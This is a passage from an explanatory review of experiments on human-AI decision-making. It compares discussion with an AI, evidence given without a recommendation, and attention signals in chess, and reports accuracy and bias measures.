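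The discussion group accepted 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65% for the group with ordinary explanations. It rejected 32% of the right ones, compared with 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages give a d′ of about 0.54 with discussion and 0.17 without it, and a c of 0.20 with discussion and 0.47 without it. This is the clearest rise in sensitivity among the explanation designs discussed so far. Both groups had judged first, so it is also an improvement over a first judgment alone.

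But people could have achieved about the same result by ignoring the AI. Ma and colleagues had chosen hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time on their own and ignores the AI will, on average, contradict 60% of its wrong predictions and 40% of its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, even though the person never judged the advice.

The participants' behaviour partly fits this explanation. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people in the discussion group switched to its answer 23% of the time, compared with 51% in the group with ordinary explanations. The discussion group's estimates typically moved less than a tenth of the way towards the AI's. They were right on 59.8% of cases, significantly more than the 52.4% with ordinary explanations but not significantly more than people working alone. An AI that gives way when challenged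 may also have made it easier for them to keep their first answer.

The study used only four applicants, and the AI was wrong about two of them, so the result may also depend on those particular cases. Ma and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say it is uncertain whether discussion would help if the AI were more accurate. People who stuck to their own answers would then reject good advice more often.

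The AI also had a bias, which the researchers had not planted. It raised an applicant's chances by 11 percentage points if they were from the United States and lowered them by four if they were from Asia. In the discussions, 15 of the 48 participants identified biases in the AI's opinions, and one of them asked why an applicant's country mattered at all. The share who identified biases was far higher than in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, but these participants could see the country listed as a factor with a number beside it, so they didn't have to spot a pattern across many cases.

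The discussion may not have helped them notice. People with ordinary explanations also saw how much each fact contributed, but they had no chat in which to object, so there is no record of how many noticed. It is also unclear whether the 15 made better decisions about the applicants. As with the highlighted words in the biographies, a reviewer can know that a factor is unfair without knowing whether a particular applicant would have been admitted.

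### Evidence without a recommendation

Another way to make people weigh the evidence is to give them no recommendation. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023, calling it "evaluative AI". The system offers evidence for and against each option, and the person decides which evidence to look at and what to conclude from it.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6, twice the basic payment.

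Kornowicz scored the estimates by the squared distance from the truth, known as the Brier score. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

| What people saw | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
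| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the two without it, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People who had to request the evidence had the worst average score, and people who saw only the recommendation had the best.

In the evaluative group, 63% of participants opened both sides of the evidence for all four people they were judging, usually within a few seconds of each other. When asked how they had decided, participants in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about those people, while participants without AI mentioned 3.1. The evaluative group may have relied on the AI to weigh the evidence for them, or they may only have had something else to write about.

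The evidence was also not fully independent of the AI's recommendation, because Kornowicz produced it by splitting the AI's own estimate into the contribution of each fact. Someone who added up the pros and cons correctly would get roughly the recommendation that the screen had left out. This would take more effort than reading the recommendation, but it wouldn't add any information that the AI lacked.

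Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) with a different result. People made better decisions when they saw evidence without a recommendation than when they saw recommendations, and took no more time. They estimated house prices from six facts, rather than incomes from 20, and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Six facts are easier to weigh, which may be why the approach worked better. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much the evidence helped.

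In Miller's own later experiment, the word puzzle study with Benk, people who got evidence without a recommendation took much longer but were not significantly more accurate. Compared with people who had no AI, people's threshold for saying that a theme was present was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With evidence and no recommendation, the threshold was not significantly different from that of people who had no AI.

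People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their threshold for saying so was no different from other people's. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to the "hidden bias" that recommendations introduce.

"Bias" here means a change in people's threshold for saying that a theme is present, not unfairness to a group, and the change may not have been harmful. The starting threshold in the study's model was 1.16, which means people were very reluctant to say a theme was present. If themes were present about half the time, moving the threshold closer to zero would usually have been an improvement. Keeping people's own threshold is useful only when it suits the task. The study's d′ measures how well people found themes, so it doesn't show whether either design made them better at spotting wrong recommendations.

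### Telling people where to look

Evidence alone doesn't show people which decisions deserve more thought. A system could flag those decisions without offering an answer or any evidence. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call such a flag an attention signal, and a recommended choice an action signal. They compared the two in a chess experiment, which RealKM (2026) traces to their 2025 paper *Action vs. attention signals for human-ai collaboration*.

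About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moments as critical. They also played games without help.

Players did better when the AI showed them the best move, or only told them to pay attention, than when they had no help. When it showed them the move, they found the best move more often, but they then played worse on the following moves, made more mistakes and took longer to decide. When it only told them to pay attention, they improved less on that move but also played better afterwards. For expert players, attention signals gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players gained less.

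This is the strongest evidence for getting people to think harder. Players had to find the move themselves, and the extra thought improved their decisions, whereas longer reading and discussion often didn't. But the signal also gave players useful information, because they had too little time to study every position equally and it correctly marked the ones where more thought would help. The larger benefit for experts also fits the view that effort helps people who have the knowledge to use it.

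Poulidis and colleagues think that showing players the best move interrupted their thinking and left them unprepared for what came next. Another possible explanation is that the best move led weaker players into positions that were too difficult for them, however hard they had been thinking. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move for a strong AI assumes equally strong moves afterwards, which a person may not find. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing players who reached the same position by finding the best move themselves with players who had been shown it.

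The experiment also can't show whether attention signals help people contradict wrong advice, because the AI's advice was highly accurate and the signals themselves gave no advice. A flag can't push people towards a wrong answer as a recommendation can, but people may miss cases that the system fails to flag. Skitka's students who had an aid missed far more of the events it didn't announce than students without an aid did. The British breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag than they found without the AI. If software marks ten of a recruiter's 200 files for close attention, she may read the other 190 less carefully than she would have without it.

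A comparison between applicants may be the most useful thing to flag when recommendations are biased against a group. Software could show a recruiter two applicants with similar qualifications whose scores differ by ten points, without indicating which score is wrong. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, people who could see such pairs corrected part of the gap, even though many of them didn't report bias. The flag would show the recruiter information that a single file can't contain, but she would still have to decide which score to change. It wouldn't help an applicant with no close match in the pool.
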